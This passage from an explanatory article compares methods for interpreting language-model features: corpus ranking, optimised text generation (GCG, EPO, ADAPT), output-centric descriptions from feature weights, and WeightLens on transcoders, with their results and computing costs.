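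A broader test compared generated texts with 100 million tokens of the Pile, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the generated texts reached higher values than the corpus. When their cross-entropy had to stay below 6, the corpus reached slightly higher values. The advantage of generation for these directions therefore came from unusual text.

Thompson and colleagues also tested which tokens mattered by replacing one token at a time and measuring how far the activation fell. This is like covering part of an image with a grey square, except that the replacement is a real token. The new text may still make no sense.

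### Better searches for sparse autoencoder features

More recent work generates texts that activate sparse autoencoder features. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared four search methods, including their own, ADAPT, on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT first builds texts by adding likely tokens, then swaps tokens. It also keeps several groups of texts separate, so that variants of one early success don't replace all the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of the features and than EPO for 79%.

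Their experiments help explain why this kind of search is unreliable. Replacements that the gradient ranked highly were hardly more likely to raise the activation than lower-ranked ones, although they accounted for more of the large gains. Runs of GCG from the same starting text often reached very different activations, with a median spread of 20% of the highest activation in the corpus.

They also questioned whether the text needs to be fluent. A penalty on improbable text made GCG's results no easier to interpret, and strong penalties lowered the activation. Results with higher activation were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.65. Three raters judged the texts for 60 features and gave ADAPT higher marks than GCG. But the raters could see a description of each feature and its top corpus passages, so they were judging whether a generated text matched a known answer, which is easier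 than finding the answer from the text alone.

*ContextBench* (2025) offers a standard test for methods that change a text to activate a chosen feature, with fluency as part of the goal. One method developed with it keeps the tokens on which the feature is most active and has a second model rewrite the rest. This makes the text more readable, but the second model's words may have nothing to do with the feature, like the grass that an image generator may put under a lawn mower.

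### Reading the weights instead

Some network-centric methods for language models compare a unit's weights directly with the vocabulary, without generating any input. This is possible because a language model's inputs and outputs are tokens.

When a feature is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its direction, to the model's running calculation. The model's last step turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Applying that last step to the direction alone shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Suppose that the direction is (2, −1), and the last step has the weights (3, 1) for "war" and (−1, 2) for "peace". The feature then raises the score of "war" by 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and changes that of "peace" by −2 − 2 = −4. (The real calculation includes a rescaling step.)

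This method describes what a feature does, whereas ranking shows what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two differ. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes words to do with war more likely. These facts together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

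Researchers compared three kinds of evidence that a language model could use to label a feature. The first was the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The second was the 50 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The third was the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied processed 32 random pieces of text. This last method needs some text, but the text doesn't have to activate the feature.

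Each label had to pass two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation.
- For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two other features. A language model then had to pick the text that matched the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

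Across about 12,000 features and neurons in four models, labels based on top passages generally did better on the input test, and labels based on output did better on the output test. The differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources was usually best on both tests. The tests are fairly easy, since a vague label can pass the input test if the feature is even slightly more active on the right sentences. Still, the results show that a label based on top passages can be a poor guide for controlling a model by amplifying a feature.

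Output-based labels also help with "dead" features, for which researchers have found no activating text. Researchers can't label such a feature from a ranking of activating texts, but its weights still promote certain tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activated some features previously thought to be dead.

### Can weights also reveal what activates a feature?

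WeightLens, the other method in *Circuit Insights*, derives a description of the input from the weights. It works on transcoders, networks that each imitate one of the model's layers using a few active features at a time. The strength of the link between two transcoder features in different layers can be calculated from their weights.

For each feature, WeightLens finds tokens whose embeddings match the feature's input weights unusually well. It also finds earlier-layer features with unusually strong links to the feature, and adds the tokens that describe them. It then runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature. The method needs no corpus, and no second language model to write the label.

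Describing a feature from its weights can require looking at its links to earlier features. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature in layer 20 responds to the word "all", but the tokens that best match its input weights include "Penh" and "Gaulle", which don't activate it. The feature has a very strong link from one in layer 18, whose best matches are "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens can therefore use the layer 18 feature's description for the layer 20 feature.

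The check on single tokens prevents many errors but also discards some correct answers. For example, one feature is active on computer code that draws graphs. It has a strong link from a feature for words such as "plots", but "plots" alone doesn't activate it, so WeightLens discarded that word. It kept only "receptor", which does activate the feature but hardly explains its response to code.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with two sources of activation-based labels, Neuronpedia and MaxAct*, on about 250 features per layer, using a language model as the judge. WeightLens did as well or better at naming something that reliably activates a feature. The activation-based labels covered more of what activates it, probably because many features depend on context as well as on single words. WeightLens found a confirmed description for 59% of the features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma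 2 2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Where it found none, the activation-based labels tended to be poor too, so these features seem hard to describe with either approach.

### Why ranking is still the usual method

The usual way to explain sparse autoencoder features is still to rank a corpus and have a language model write the labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues called it the common method in 2025, and Cardoso and colleagues called it the standard approach in 2026, although both were proposing alternatives.

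Computing time is the main reason to rank existing texts rather than generate new ones. As with images, a ranking covers every unit in one pass over the dataset, and a sparse autoencoder for one layer often has more than 16,000 features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics processor to record the activations in every layer of Gemma 2 2B for 24 million tokens. Cardoso and colleagues needed about 80 seconds to generate a text for one feature of the same model. At that rate, generating a text for each of the roughly 16,000 features in each of its 26 layers would take more than a year on one processor. The two groups used different processor models, but that can't explain such a large gap. Recording activations for even 2.3 billion tokens, at the rate Golimblevskaia and colleagues reached, would take only about 20 days.

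For a single unit, however, EPO processes fewer tokens than ranking does. One EPO run tests 76,800 texts of 12 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens. The 500 million tokens that Thompson and colleagues ranked are equivalent to more than 500 such runs. With 60 runs per neuron, as in their most detailed example, ranking processes fewer tokens than EPO for about ten neurons or more.

The dataset-centric approach is also convenient. Neuronpedia already stores top-activating passages and labels for many public models, so researchers using these models may not have to run anything. Cardoso and colleagues themselves used it to choose their features and to judge whether a generated text had reached a high activation.
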